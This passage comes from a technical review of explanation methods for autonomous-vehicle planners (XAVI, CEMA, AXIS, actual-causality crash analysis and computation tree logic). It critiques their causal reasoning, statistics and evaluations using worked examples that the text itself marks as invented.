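The results are less convincing at the junction, where the ego vehicle pulls out while a car with priority waits to turn. Traffic drives on the right in this version, so the ego vehicle is turning right and the other car left. XAVI had to explain why the ego vehicle hadn't turned left or gone straight. Its explanation was that the vehicle would not have reached its goal, which is true of any wrong turn. In some runs it added a cause, "because vehicle 1 likely turns left". This explanation is wrong, because the ego vehicle's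 goal was to the right and turning left would have missed it even on an empty road. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that vehicle 1 affects the ego vehicle's motion but isn't directly responsible for this outcome.

A passenger at that junction would more likely ask, "Why did you pull out instead of waiting?" The evaluation didn't include this question, and XAVI would have difficulty answering it. Giving way is one of the manoeuvres inside Exit-right, so pulling out early and waiting first are the same macro action, and the network has no variable that distinguishes them.

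The handwritten explanations are also a limited standard, because Gyevnar and Albrecht co-wrote both papers and the explanations are an expert reading of each scene, not a test of what changed the planner's decision. Agreement with them shows that XAVI can produce plausible reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They reasonably suggest that longer explanations may be harder to follow, but they didn't run a user study to test this.

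### Comparing the network with the planner

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that XAVI, for the variables it covers, follows the steps of the search without changing, removing or adding information. The two papers' algorithms give reasons to doubt this. The reasons below are this report's analysis, not findings from either paper, and the numbers come from the invented example.

The network has an arrow from the other vehicles' trajectories to the ego vehicle's macro actions. But in Albrecht and colleagues' algorithm, the search chooses the first macro action by UCB1, which uses only the values and visit counts from earlier simulations. According to *Overwriting MCTS*, a page of IGP2's documentation, the search selects each new macro action using the values already stored in the node. The first macro action of simulation 21 therefore does not depend on whether the other car is about to turn right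 or go straight on in that simulation.

The traffic influences the decision indirectly, because trajectories affect rewards, rewards affect values, and values affect the final choice. For example, if the ego vehicle stays in its lane and the other car brakes to turn, the drive takes longer and earns a lower reward. The search backs up this reward, which lowers the value of Continue, so later simulations choose Continue less often.

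XAVI's network has no arrow for the start of that chain. Its reward components depend only on the ego vehicle's macro actions, as the term $p(R_c \mid \Omega)$ shows. Once the ego vehicle's plan is fixed, the time to goal in the network doesn't depend on what the car in front does, even though that car causes the entire delay in the simulator.

This explains how XAVI could attribute a missed goal to a car that had nothing to do with it. With the ego vehicle's plan held fixed, the network can't trace an effect on the reward to a particular vehicle, so it can't support the "because" in XAVI's explanation.

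If the first macro action doesn't depend on the traffic drawn for the same simulation, any difference between the divergences at that step, and any ranking based on it, is due to chance in sampling. In the example, the planner chose Continue in two of the four simulations in which the other car went straight on and in about a third of the others, but four simulations are too few to show an effect. Further down the tree, the traffic can have a real effect, because a crash ends a simulation early and leaves the remaining steps empty. However, the questions in XAVI's evaluation were all about the first step.

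Even so, the ranking will often put the correct trajectory first. The right turn occurred in 26 of the 30 simulations, so the shares among those 26 could not differ much from the overall shares. Ranking the smallest divergence first therefore tends to pick the other car's most likely behaviour. In a scene with one important car, that behaviour is usually a good answer, whether or not the calculation has measured any influence.

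With more cars, the method can cite an irrelevant one as a cause. Suppose a second car, on a side road that never brings it near the ego vehicle, has two equally likely goals. In the 15 simulations with one goal, the ego vehicle's actions happen to split 6, 6 and 3, and in the 15 with the other they split 6, 5 and 4. The divergences are about 0.006 and 0.005 bits, and because they aren't equal, XAVI doesn't exclude the car. Both are far smaller than the 0.084 for the first car going straight on, so the irrelevant car ranks second and third, and an explanation that gives two causes would include it.

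The formula can also give an infinite divergence. This would happen if none of the four straight-on simulations had begun with Exit-right, because the conditional probability of Exit-right would then be zero. If four of the 30 simulations were picked at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them began with Exit-right. The paper doesn't describe a correction for this.

It is also unclear how XAVI obtains different distributions for different traffic. According to its documentation, IGP2's planning code identifies each node by the ego vehicle's sequence of macro actions, so two simulations that begin with Change-left reach the same node whatever the other cars do. The visit counts at that node therefore can't by themselves show how the choice varied with traffic. XAVI would have to split the counts by the sampled trajectories. This is possible because the software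 stores which behaviour it drew for the other vehicles, but the paper's description of the counting doesn't include this step.

An obvious fix is to let the rewards depend on the traffic as well as the ego vehicle's plan. In the example, this means splitting the 11 Continue simulations by the other car's goal.

| Other car | Simulations | Crashed | Mean time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right | 9 | 3 | 10.0 s |
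| Goes straight on | 2 | 0 | 6.0 s |

The two rows still average nine seconds, but they show how the result of staying in lane depends on the other car, which the original network did not. If the other car turns off, staying is slow and dangerous. If it goes straight on, staying takes six seconds, no longer than the lane change, so the other car's turn accounts for the entire delay.

The second row comes from only two simulations. If they took 5.0 and 7.0 seconds, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about −7 to 19 seconds, which is too wide to be useful. The matching figure for Change-left comes from one simulation, which is too few to calculate a variance. At the rates in the example, the planner would need about 450 simulations to collect 30 in which the ego vehicle continued and the other car went straight on. With two nearby cars and two trajectories per goal,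 the groups would be even smaller.

Leaving out the arrow from traffic to rewards pools simulations that would otherwise be too few to average, but the network can no longer show how the traffic affected the rewards.

XAVI's probability for each action is the share of simulations that tried it, not a measure of how well the action scored. With 30 simulations and the standard exploration constant of $\sqrt{2}$, the default in IGP2's code, the exploration bonus can keep these shares fairly even. In the example, Change-left has 40% and Continue 37%, although one never crashed and the other crashed in more than a quarter of its simulations. IGP2 doesn't use the shares to make its final choice, so they can change without the decision changing.

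The shares also affect adverbs such as "likely" in XAVI's explanations. When a passenger names only the first action of an alternative, XAVI fills in the rest, weighting each continuation by how often the search tried it. "Likely reached the goal" therefore depends partly on how many poor continuations the search explored, even though a vehicle that had really taken the alternative would have gone on to choose a good one.

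**Averages and maxima.** The same problem affects the rewards. Suppose nine of the 12 Change-left simulations stayed in the left lane and took 5.4 seconds on average, while three moved back behind the slow car and took 7.8. The average is 6.0 seconds. But IGP2 backs up the value of the best next action, so if we consider only time, it values the lane change at close to 5.4 seconds.

XAVI uses both figures, depending on the question. If the vehicle changes lanes, the factual plan is the full sequence Change-left and Continue, with a mean of 5.4 seconds. If the vehicle stays in its lane and the passenger asks why it didn't change, the alternative is Change-left followed by anything, so its mean of 6.0 seconds includes the worse continuations that the search tried.

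This tends to make the planner's choice look better than the planner calculated it to be. If staying had taken 5.3 seconds, IGP2 would have calculated a difference of about 0.1 seconds, and XAVI a difference of 0.7 seconds. The passenger would hear "slower" in either case, because the grammar has no term for nearly equal plans and uses "equal" only when the difference is exactly zero.

A faithful explanation has to report the number the planner based its decision on, even though the average may well be a better estimate after so few simulations.

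The network multiplies the probabilities of the reward components as if they were independent once the plan is fixed. They aren't, because a simulation that crashes has none of the other components. In the example, the four components needed for "done" are all present in the same eight of the 11 Continue simulations. Multiplying their probabilities gives a $(8/11)^4$, or 28%, chance of reaching the goal, when the true share is 73%. An easy fix is to count the outcomes directly. XAVI's software may do so, but the published factorisation gives the wrong answer whenever the same plan sometimes crashes and sometimes succeeds.

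The order of the effects has a similar weakness. The formula for $\Delta R$ compares seconds with units of jerk and angular acceleration, and ranks the largest number first. Unless the stored components already include the weights from IGP2's reward function, the order depends on the units. A three-second delay that ranks first might rank last if it were measured in minutes, even though the planner's decision would be the same.

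XAVI's outputs still aren't arbitrary, because the outcomes and times in them come from simulations that the planner ran and used. "Going straight would probably have been slower" is a fair summary of those simulations, as long as there are enough of them and reporting only the most likely outcome doesn't hide crashes. The simulations provide much weaker support for the cause given after "because".

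### What Gyevnar and colleagues concede

In a blog post about the wider project, *Cars that Explain*, Gyevnar writes that explanations must be entirely sound, meaning faithful to the process they explain, and that an unsound one could be misleading or incorrect. The XAVI paper states that it has no formal proof of soundness and so can't claim total faithfulness to IGP2. It says the network omits, for example, the individual time steps of each simulation and the way the search updates its action values. The second omission is serious because IGP2 uses those values to choose its actions.

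Gyevnar and colleagues also concede that XAVI's causes are too coarse. XAVI can describe other vehicles only by their macro actions, so it gave the same cause in two different situations, that the other car changes right and then exits right. In the first, going straight would have been slower, and in the second it would have led to a collision. The researchers say the passenger should hear in the first case that the other car is braking for its turn, and in the second that it cut in unexpectedly. According to the project page *Explainable AI*, a successor, CEMA, was developed because XAVI lacked such low-level causes.

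Coarseness may also matter to passengers. In the paper on CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that used only tactical causes, such as lane changes and turns, had little effect on drivers' trust. They add that a causal model of traffic specified in advance, with every relevant influence, is hard to build and hard for users to understand, may grow too large to handle, and may need frequent recalculation as the traffic changes. XAVI addresses the last problem by building a new network after each planning run, but always with the same set of arrows.

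XAVI also can't determine whether a vehicle with only one predicted goal and trajectory influenced the decision. Such a vehicle does the same thing in every simulation, so the distribution of the ego vehicle's actions given that trajectory is the same as the overall distribution, and the divergence is zero. A lorry that has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane would be the most obvious reason to change lanes, but its divergence would be zero because it is predicted to stay where it is. The better goal recognition works, the more often it will settle on a single prediction, and the less the ranking can measure. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest removing each vehicle in turn and planning again, though they expect this to take a lot of computation.

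XAVI also needs the question in machine-readable form, with the alternative already translated into macro actions. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote these queries by hand and leave the translation of ordinary speech to later work. Even with a perfect translation, XAVI would sometimes fail, because the passenger may ask about an action that isn't in the tree. IGP2 includes Stop in its search only when there is a stopping goal ahead in the lane, so there may be no simulations from which to answer "Why didn't you just stop?" The researchers call for a principled way to handle such gaps but don't provide one.

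## Finding causes by simulating the scene again

XAVI uses only the simulations that IGP2 ran while it was deciding. Its successor, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), goes back to a moment before the decision and runs many new simulations from there. Gyevnar and colleagues based it on a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, according to which people look for causes by imagining variations on what happened and noticing which events tend to go with the outcome. CEMA needs only a program that can generate plausible futures from a given moment, such as the one in IGP2, and not a ready-made graph of causes.

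The new simulations show what the planner responds to in similar situations, but they are only indirect evidence of how it calculated the original decision.

### From a question to a ranked list

Suppose the passenger asks, "Why did you change lanes?" Gyevnar and colleagues translated such questions into code by hand, specifying the action, the tense and the time of asking. CEMA uses this to work out when the lane change began. It then rolls the scene back to just before the lane change to find a purpose, or further back, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action, to find a mechanism. The earlier start lets the simulations differ in how the other car got in the way.

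From that point CEMA simulates 100 alternative versions of the scene, or "worlds". In each world it draws a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle from IGP2's predictions, and the ego vehicle drives on towards its own goal. IGP2 sometimes gives a possible behaviour a probability close to zero, so CEMA first evens out the probabilities:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the original probability of option $i$, $d$ is the number of options and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With two options, probabilities of 1 and 0 become 0.92 and 0.08, so a behaviour the planner had ruled out turns up in about eight of the 100 worlds. This partly solves XAVI's problem with vehicles whose behaviour the planner considers certain, but it doesn't help when the list contains only one option.

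CEMA then marks each world with a 1 if the lane change happens in it and a 0 if it doesn't.

For a mechanism, it cuts each world in two at the moment when the real lane change began. It describes every vehicle in each part with yes-or-no features, such as whether the vehicle slows down, whether it is slower than the ego vehicle, whether it stops and which macro action it spends longest on. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best predict the lane change from the features:

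$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $p$ is the probability of the lane change, $x_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is its weight. The features with the largest weights become the causes.

To find the purpose of a lane change, CEMA takes the average of each reward component in the simulated worlds with the lane change and subtracts the average in the worlds without it. It ranks the components by this difference, largest first, and a simple text generator turns the top ones into a sentence.

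### When a correlation is a cause

In this invented example, CEMA has simulated 100 worlds.

| Other car | Worlds | Ego vehicle changes lanes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Doesn't slow down | 60 | 9 | 15% |

When slowing down is the only feature, its weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio, $\ln\left(\frac{34/6}{9/51}\right) \approx 3.47$. The standard error is about 0.57, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance.

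The gap of 70 percentage points could still not be causal. In real traffic, heavy rain might make the other car slow down and also make the ego vehicle change lanes. CEMA's simulation can exclude hidden factors like this because it draws the other car's behaviour at random. If the planner then chooses its action in response to what the other car does, the gap measures a causal effect, as it would in a randomised trial.

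It isn't clear that the planner responds this way. Gyevnar and colleagues' description suggests that each world is a single simulation from IGP2's tree search. If so, the objection to XAVI applies here too, and the first choice can't depend on what the other car is about to do. That choice could then hardly produce a gap of 85% to 15%. Running a complete new search in each world, once the other car has or hasn't begun to slow down, would remove the doubt, but answering one question would take 100 searches.

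The method can also reverse cause and effect. The second part of each world covers the driving after the lane change would have begun, and "slower than the ego vehicle" depends on both vehicles' speeds. If the ego vehicle stays behind a slowing car, it has to slow to the same speed, but if it changes lanes, it keeps its speed and the other car is slower. The feature would therefore correlate with the lane change even if the planner had chosen at random. When CEMA answers that the other car "is slower than us", part of the supposed cause may be a result of the lane change. Features from the first part of each world are safer because they describe the driving before the lane change.

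CEMA also has difficulty separating features that occur together, because it samples whole trajectories. For example, a car that is about to turn right also slows down. If "slows down" and "turns right" are true in exactly the same 40 worlds, the data determine only the sum of their weights, 3.47, and the split between them depends on the fitting method. A passenger may not care which feature ranks first, but an engineer who wants to know whether the planner reacts to the braking or to the predicted turn needs worlds in which the car brakes without turning.

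The calculation for purposes can mislead. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on the average effect in a randomised trial, but the planner does not change lanes at random. It mostly does so when the other car slows down. Suppose that the car always reaches the goal in 6 seconds if it changes lanes, while staying in its lane takes 9 seconds behind a slowing car and 5.5 seconds otherwise. The average time is then 6.0 seconds in the 43 worlds with a lane change and 5.9 seconds in the 57 without one, because only six of those 57 have a slowing car. The lane change appears to add a tenth of a second, although it saves three seconds when the other car slows down, which is the situation the passenger is asking about.

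This is why the shorter rollback for purposes matters. By the time the lane change begins, the other car is already braking, so it might slow down in 80 of the 100 worlds. If the ego vehicle changes lanes at the same rates as before, the average time becomes 6.0 seconds with the lane change and 6.9 without it. The lane change now appears to save time, but only about one second. Comparing worlds in which the other car behaves the same way would show the full saving of three seconds.

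### What CEMA got right

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the four IGP2 scenes, using five invented conversations between a passenger and the vehicle. The causes it found agreed with the explanations that Albrecht and colleagues had written by hand, the same limited standard used for XAVI. For the lane change, the mechanisms included the other car cutting in as well as slowing down.

CEMA can also answer questions that XAVI can't represent. When the passenger at the junction asks why the vehicle didn't stop to give way, CEMA's answer is that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. At the roundabout, its answer is "Not stopping doesn't cause a collision". That is a strong claim to base on at most 100 simulated worlds. Even if none of them ended in a crash, they could exclude only crash risks above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

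To test whether irrelevant traffic would confuse CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues added two lanes to the lane-change scene and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which gave 180 features. CEMA still found the most important causes. This is encouraging because there are more features than worlds. With 100 worlds, about one irrelevant feature in 20 will have a correlation of 0.2 or more with the lane change by chance, so eight or nine features would wrongly look like causes. A strong cause still stands out (in the invented example the correlation is 0.69), but a weak one might not.

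They also repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 worlds, and with values of $\alpha$ up to about 32, at which all the predicted behaviours become almost equally likely. They conclude that CEMA tolerates inaccurate predictions, because the weights hardly changed. But a weight in logistic regression doesn't depend much on how common its feature is. If the other car slowed down in 80 of the 100 worlds instead of 40, and the ego vehicle responded at the same rates, the weight would still be 3.47. The test also changes only how often each predicted behaviour occurs, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something that isn't on the planner's list.

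### What people thought of the explanations

The evidence about passengers comes from two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 54 people watched short overhead animations of driving scenes and explained in their own words what the self-driving car did and why. For each of the four test scenes, Gyevnar and colleagues selected 25 of the best answers to compare with CEMA's. They also released a larger collection called HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), which contains 1,308 explanations of 14 scenes, with at least five annotations for each.

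In a study separate from the CEMA tests, Gyevnar and colleagues examined the explanations in HEADD and found that people often described the car as having goals and beliefs. Whether the writer was explaining a human driver or a self-driving car made no difference to how good the explanation seemed or how much it seemed to be about purpose.

In the second survey, 200 people each saw two of the four scenes and rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5. The pool for each scene had five explanations from CEMA and 25 from people. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw CEMA's explanations in bold and learned that they came from the vehicle. These are the estimated ratings for people with no experience of automated driving, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

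| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Not in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

According to the paper's main text, CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were *not* in bold, but the coefficients show the opposite. When people didn't know which explanations were CEMA's, they rated them the same as the human ones. Telling them raised CEMA's rating by 0.22, even though the explanations were identical. Matching hand-picked human explanations is still a good result for an automatic system, although the people who wrote them were not driving experts.

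The survey also measured trust with nine questions about self-driving cars. About half the participants answered them before reading any explanations, and the rest answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, with a standard error of 0.05. That group had read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's explanations alone.

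The standard error is also probably too small. The statistical model allows for differences between the nine questions but not between people, so it treats 200 people's answers as about 1,800 independent ones. Someone who distrusts self-driving cars is likely to give low answers to most of the questions. If one person's answers correlate at only 0.3, the standard error is closer to 0.10, and a gain of 0.11 could easily be chance.

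Gyevnar and colleagues found that people who rated CEMA's explanations one point higher had about 0.35 points more trust, compared with 0.12 for the human explanations. They suggest that CEMA may therefore be better at raising trust. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The link could also run the other way, since people who already trust self-driving cars may like the car's own explanations more. Previous experience of automated driving went with 0.33 points more trust, three times the gain from reading explanations. Some participants commented that they would rather the car drove more cautiously, and an explanation can't do much about that. (Whether more trust is a good thing is a separate question.)

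### Letting a language model question the simulator

Gyevnar and colleagues considered ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as an alternative to CEMA and gave it written descriptions of the four scenes. It had no way to test its guesses. It found the right causes in two scenes and failed in the other two. At the junction, it kept answering that the vehicle should have given way.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that lets a language model send four kinds of query to a driving simulator.

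| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| ADD | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| REMOVE | Takes a vehicle out of the scene from the start |
| WHATIF | Makes a vehicle carry out given macro actions from a given time |
| WHAT | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The model first receives the passenger's question and a text description of the scene. In each round it chooses one query, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result into text, including the reward components. The model then writes a provisional explanation. It stops when it decides it has enough information, or after ten rounds, and then writes a final explanation from everything it has seen. Most models stopped early, and the average was about five rounds.

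In the lane-change scene, DeepSeek-R1 reported two such tests. The ego vehicle stayed in its lane both when the simulator stopped the other car from cutting in and when the other car was absent. These tests find a cause more directly than CEMA's correlations, because each query changes one thing and returns the result to the model. A suitable WHATIF query could also make the car brake without turning.

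However, a query returns only one run, so if the planner draws random numbers, the result may be due to chance. CEMA at least counts outcomes across 100 simulated worlds. The written explanation also may not follow from the runs. In round seven, Llama 3.3 often removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before, then based its explanation only on that latest result. Its scores fell that round and mostly recovered in the next.

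### How much AXIS improved the explanations

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Five scenes had ordinary traffic, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had hidden vehicles. Each scene had one to three questions, for a total of 22. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, scored the explanations' correctness from 1 to 5 against a description written by the researchers. It also used each explanation to guess the ego vehicle's goal and next action, with four options for each.

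In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS. Guesses are given as the number correct out of 22.

| Model | Correctness | Goals guessed | Next actions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
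| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction for four, but action prediction fell for three, by one, two and three answers. With only 22 questions, most of these changes are too small to mean much. The clearest change is Llama's rise from 6 to 14 correct answers, but the judge got about 12 right with no explanation, so most of that improvement came from Llama's explanations no longer misleading the judge.

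A more basic problem with the correctness scores is that Gyevnár and colleagues chose which AXIS explanation to evaluate using the same scores they then reported. For each question, they took the explanation from the round with the best combination of correctness and preference scores, where preference covers qualities such as completeness and sufficient detail. The language model on its own had only one attempt.

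Choosing the best of several attempts raises the score even if the attempts are equally good. If the judge's marks for equally good explanations had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five would score 0.58 above their average. The reported gains in correctness range from 0.23 to 0.64. Selection should inflate correctness by less than 0.58, because the choice also depended on preference, but it could still account for much of the gain. In a real vehicle, there would be no expert description to help pick the best round.

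The paper's appendix gives averages over all rounds for each scene. Weighting the scenes by their number of questions gives Llama a correctness score of 3.17 with AXIS and 3.14 without it, and DeepSeek-R1 a score of 3.66 with AXIS and 3.73 without it. The other three models still gain between 0.2 and 0.7 points. These averages slightly understate the benefit of AXIS because they include early rounds, when the model has received few simulation results. Scoring the final explanation, which is what a passenger would hear, would have been fairer than either method.

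The researchers also used correctness scores from three of the ten test scenes to decide what information to give the models and how concise their explanations should be. This may have raised the scores on those scenes too.

### A language model as judge

Claude 3.5 judged the explanations but wrote none of them, so it could not favour its own work. However, Gyevnár and colleagues noticed that it often gave low preference scores to explanations without raw data, such as exact times and distances. People may find such details superfluous, and the models that wrote the explanations had been instructed to leave out raw state and action data. The judge was therefore partly penalising explanations for following the instructions, which may be one reason preference fell for three of the five models.

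The judge's reference answers aren't entirely reliable either. In the first scene, the ego vehicle moves to the right to prepare for a right turn, but the description given to the judge has it changing lanes to the left, so a correct explanation could have lost marks on both questions about that scene. As in XAVI's evaluation, an explanation counts as correct if it agrees with the researchers' account of the scene, whether or not it matches the planner's calculations.

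Gyevnár and colleagues leave a comparison with human judges to future work. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes such a comparison for language models' explanations of their own answers. Human participants do the same prediction task as the model that acts as judge.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a system's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a changed version, first without an explanation and then with one. The difference between the two guesses isolates the effect of the explanation. This test could be applied to a lane change by asking what the ego vehicle would do if the other car kept its speed. An explanation that cites the other car's braking as the cause should help the predictor answer that question if it is faithful. Guessing the vehicle's goal is a weaker test because an explanation can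 simply mention the goal.

The models tested date from December 2024 to April 2025. The paper's text names OpenAI's o1 where its tables list o4-mini. Far more capable models have come out since, and no later test of AXIS seems to have appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same simulator.

### The causes of a single crash

CEMA looks for patterns over many worlds, but a crash investigator wants to know what caused one event. Philosophers and computer scientists call this *actual causality*. The simplest test is whether the event would still have happened without the supposed cause, but it can fail. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it without her throw. Formal definitions of actual causality handle such cases.

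*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of actual causality to crashes of a simulated car. The car follows a track with round obstacles, steered by a neural network that uses a laser scan of the road ahead rather than by a search tree. The method only reruns the scene with some of the obstacles removed, without using any information from inside the network.

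They define an explanation as a set of obstacles that is enough on its own to reproduce the crash and contains no smaller set that is also enough. The set can include only obstacles that the car had detected, which excludes anything further along the track than it ever saw. The rerun must also produce the same kind of crash, which in their tests means hitting the same obstacle. Otherwise, removing an obstacle might lead to a different accident, and the method would treat the remaining obstacles as an explanation of the first one.

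With 15 obstacles there are 32,768 possible sets, so checking them all can take a long time. A faster method begins by rerunning the scene with random groups of obstacles removed. If removing a group prevents the original crash and removing any smaller group within it does not, each obstacle in the group gets a *responsibility* of 1 divided by the group's size. An obstacle that prevents the crash when removed alone scores 1, and one that must be removed with another scores ½. The program then puts obstacles back in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and searches those it has put back for a smaller set.

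Elimelech and colleagues tried this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows medians, and the faster method used 200 random reruns.

| Obstacles | Obstacles in the explanation | Reruns, checking every set | Reruns, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster method is slower in simple scenes but saves about two thirds of the work with 15 obstacles. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026) describes the saving as "orders of magnitude". The paper's closest result to that comes from a version that skips the final step and uses 100 random reruns. With 15 obstacles, this version needs 109 reruns, about a tenth as many as checking every set, but its median explanation contains 9.5 obstacles instead of three.

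Removing an obstacle is a crude change, and several obstacles often have the same responsibility. A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), also moves obstacles. An obstacle's responsibility becomes $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the crash. In the paper's example, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1. The new scores range from 0.36 to 0.90, and the top three belong to the obstacles that make up the explanation. A score of 0.90 means a shift of about 0.11 units was enough to prevent the crash, compared with about 1.8 units for a score of 0.36.

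Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles in each. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer reruns than the old one.

### Two slow cars

In a hypothetical scene, two slow cars are in the ego vehicle's lane, one behind the other, and either would be reason enough to change lanes. Each REMOVE query in AXIS takes out one vehicle. If it removes either car, the ego vehicle still changes lanes because of the other, so a language model could conclude that neither car mattered.

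The King's College method would test removing both cars together. This stops the lane change, so each car gets a responsibility of ½, and each alone counts as a sufficient explanation. CEMA can also find both cars if its worlds vary enough and the planner responds to them. If each car is slow in half the worlds, independently of the other, the ego vehicle changes lanes in all the worlds where the first car is slow and in half of those where it isn't. The same is true of the second car, so both get positive weights.

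Applying the King's College method to a planner like IGP2 would be harder than this suggests. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same scene always leads to the same drive. With a randomised search, the outcome might change after a parked van is removed only because the planner drew different random numbers. Repeating each of the 399 reruns 30 times to average out this randomness would take nearly 12,000 simulated drives.

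The method also identifies only obstacles, not the vehicle's purpose or the step of its decision that went wrong. But it works on any controller that can run in a simulator, including end-to-end networks, which have no tree or macro actions to examine. So far it has been applied only to stationary obstacles. In traffic, removing one car changes how the drivers around it behave, so a rerun may differ from the original in many ways besides the missing car.

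## Answering questions by checking the tree

Rerunning a scene can take hundreds or thousands of new simulations. Some questions need none, because the answer is already in the tree the planner built while deciding. One such question is whether any simulated lane change brought the vehicle within two seconds of another car.

*Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) describes an early system of this kind for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. A player can ask "why?" and "why not?" about any position in the finished tree. The program answers by counting how many simulations through a move reached a situation that players care about, such as the loss of a particular piece. The researchers had to list these situations by hand for each game. The program also uses confidence intervals to call some alternatives "definitely worse" and others only "probably worse".

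Computation tree logic (CTL) is a more general way to write down questions about branching futures. Computer scientists developed it in the early 1980s to reason about programs.

### Two formulas and a small tree

A basic CTL formula has two letters and a condition. The first letter is A for "on every path" or E for "on at least one path", where a path runs from the starting node to an end of the tree. The second letter is G if the condition must hold at every point along the path, F if it must hold at some point, and X if it must hold at the next node. For example,

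$$AG(\text{gap} \ge 2)$$

means that on every path, the gap to the car ahead never falls below two seconds, and

$$EF(\text{goal reached})$$

means that on at least one path, the ego vehicle reaches its goal.

In this invented version of the lane-change scene, the planner has run five simulations, each adding one node. It uses a single forecast of the traffic, so every node has one definite gap.

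| Node | Actions so far | Gap ahead | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | None | 3.0 s | No |
| L | Change-left | 3.4 s | No |
| LC | Change-left, Continue | 4.0 s | Yes |
| LR | Change-left, Change-right | 1.6 s | No |
| C | Continue | 2.3 s | No |
| CC | Continue, Continue | 2.1 s | No |

A checker works from the ends of the tree back to the root. The AG formula holds at an end node if the gap there is at least two seconds, so it holds at LC and CC but fails at LR. At any other node, it holds if the gap there is at least two seconds and the formula holds at every node directly below. It therefore holds at C, but its failure at LR makes it fail at L and then at the root.

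The EF formula holds at a node if the vehicle has reached its goal there, or if the formula holds at any node directly below. It holds at LC, so it also holds at L and the root. It fails at C and CC.

A passenger who asked whether each option kept a safe gap would hear "yes" for staying in lane and "no" for changing lanes. The "no" is misleading, since the only unsafe path is the one where the vehicle changes left and then moves back behind the slow car. The search includes poor continuations by design, and AG checks all of them. In a tree with 10,000 simulated steps, almost any rule will fail on at least one path.

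The "yes" has a different weakness because it covers only the paths that the search sampled. The planner has not yet tried changing left after Continue. If a sixth simulation tries this and the gap falls to 1.2 seconds, the AG formula no longer holds at C, although nothing on the road has changed. When engineers use CTL to verify a program, a "yes" is a proof because the checker works from a full description of what the program can do, but a search tree is incomplete.

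A single path in the tree is enough to show that an AG formula fails or that an EF formula holds, so more simulations can't overturn either result. They can overturn a satisfied AG formula or a failed EF formula, because those results depend on the absence of such a path. For a safety rule like the two-second gap, a violation found by the checker is therefore final, at least for the simulated traffic, but if the checker finds none, more simulations could still reveal one.

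### Assigning passengers to vehicles

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) applies CTL to search trees from a planner for a paratransit service, in which passengers request trips and share vehicles. The planner decides which vehicle should take each new request, but it doesn't drive the vehicles. The dispatchers who manage the vehicles ask the questions.

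Each action assigns a request to one vehicle, and each step down the tree adds another predicted request. The planner may not overfill a vehicle or keep a passenger on board beyond a set time. Its reward combines the share of requests served with how the pick-up and drop-off times compare with the requested ones.

A dispatcher asks a question by filling in the blanks of a template.

| Type of question | Example, with blanks in brackets | What the program checks |
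|---|---|---|
| Factual | Will [passenger 1] be [dropped off] [late]? | The drop-off time |
| Contrastive | Why wasn't [passenger 1] assigned to [vehicle 2]? | Capacity first, then pick-up and drop-off times |
| Tree expansion | Can you tell me more about assigning [passenger 1] to [vehicle 2]? | The same, plus whether the total travel time is reasonable |

For the factual question, the program extracts "passenger 1, drop off, late" and produces the formula

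$$AG(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

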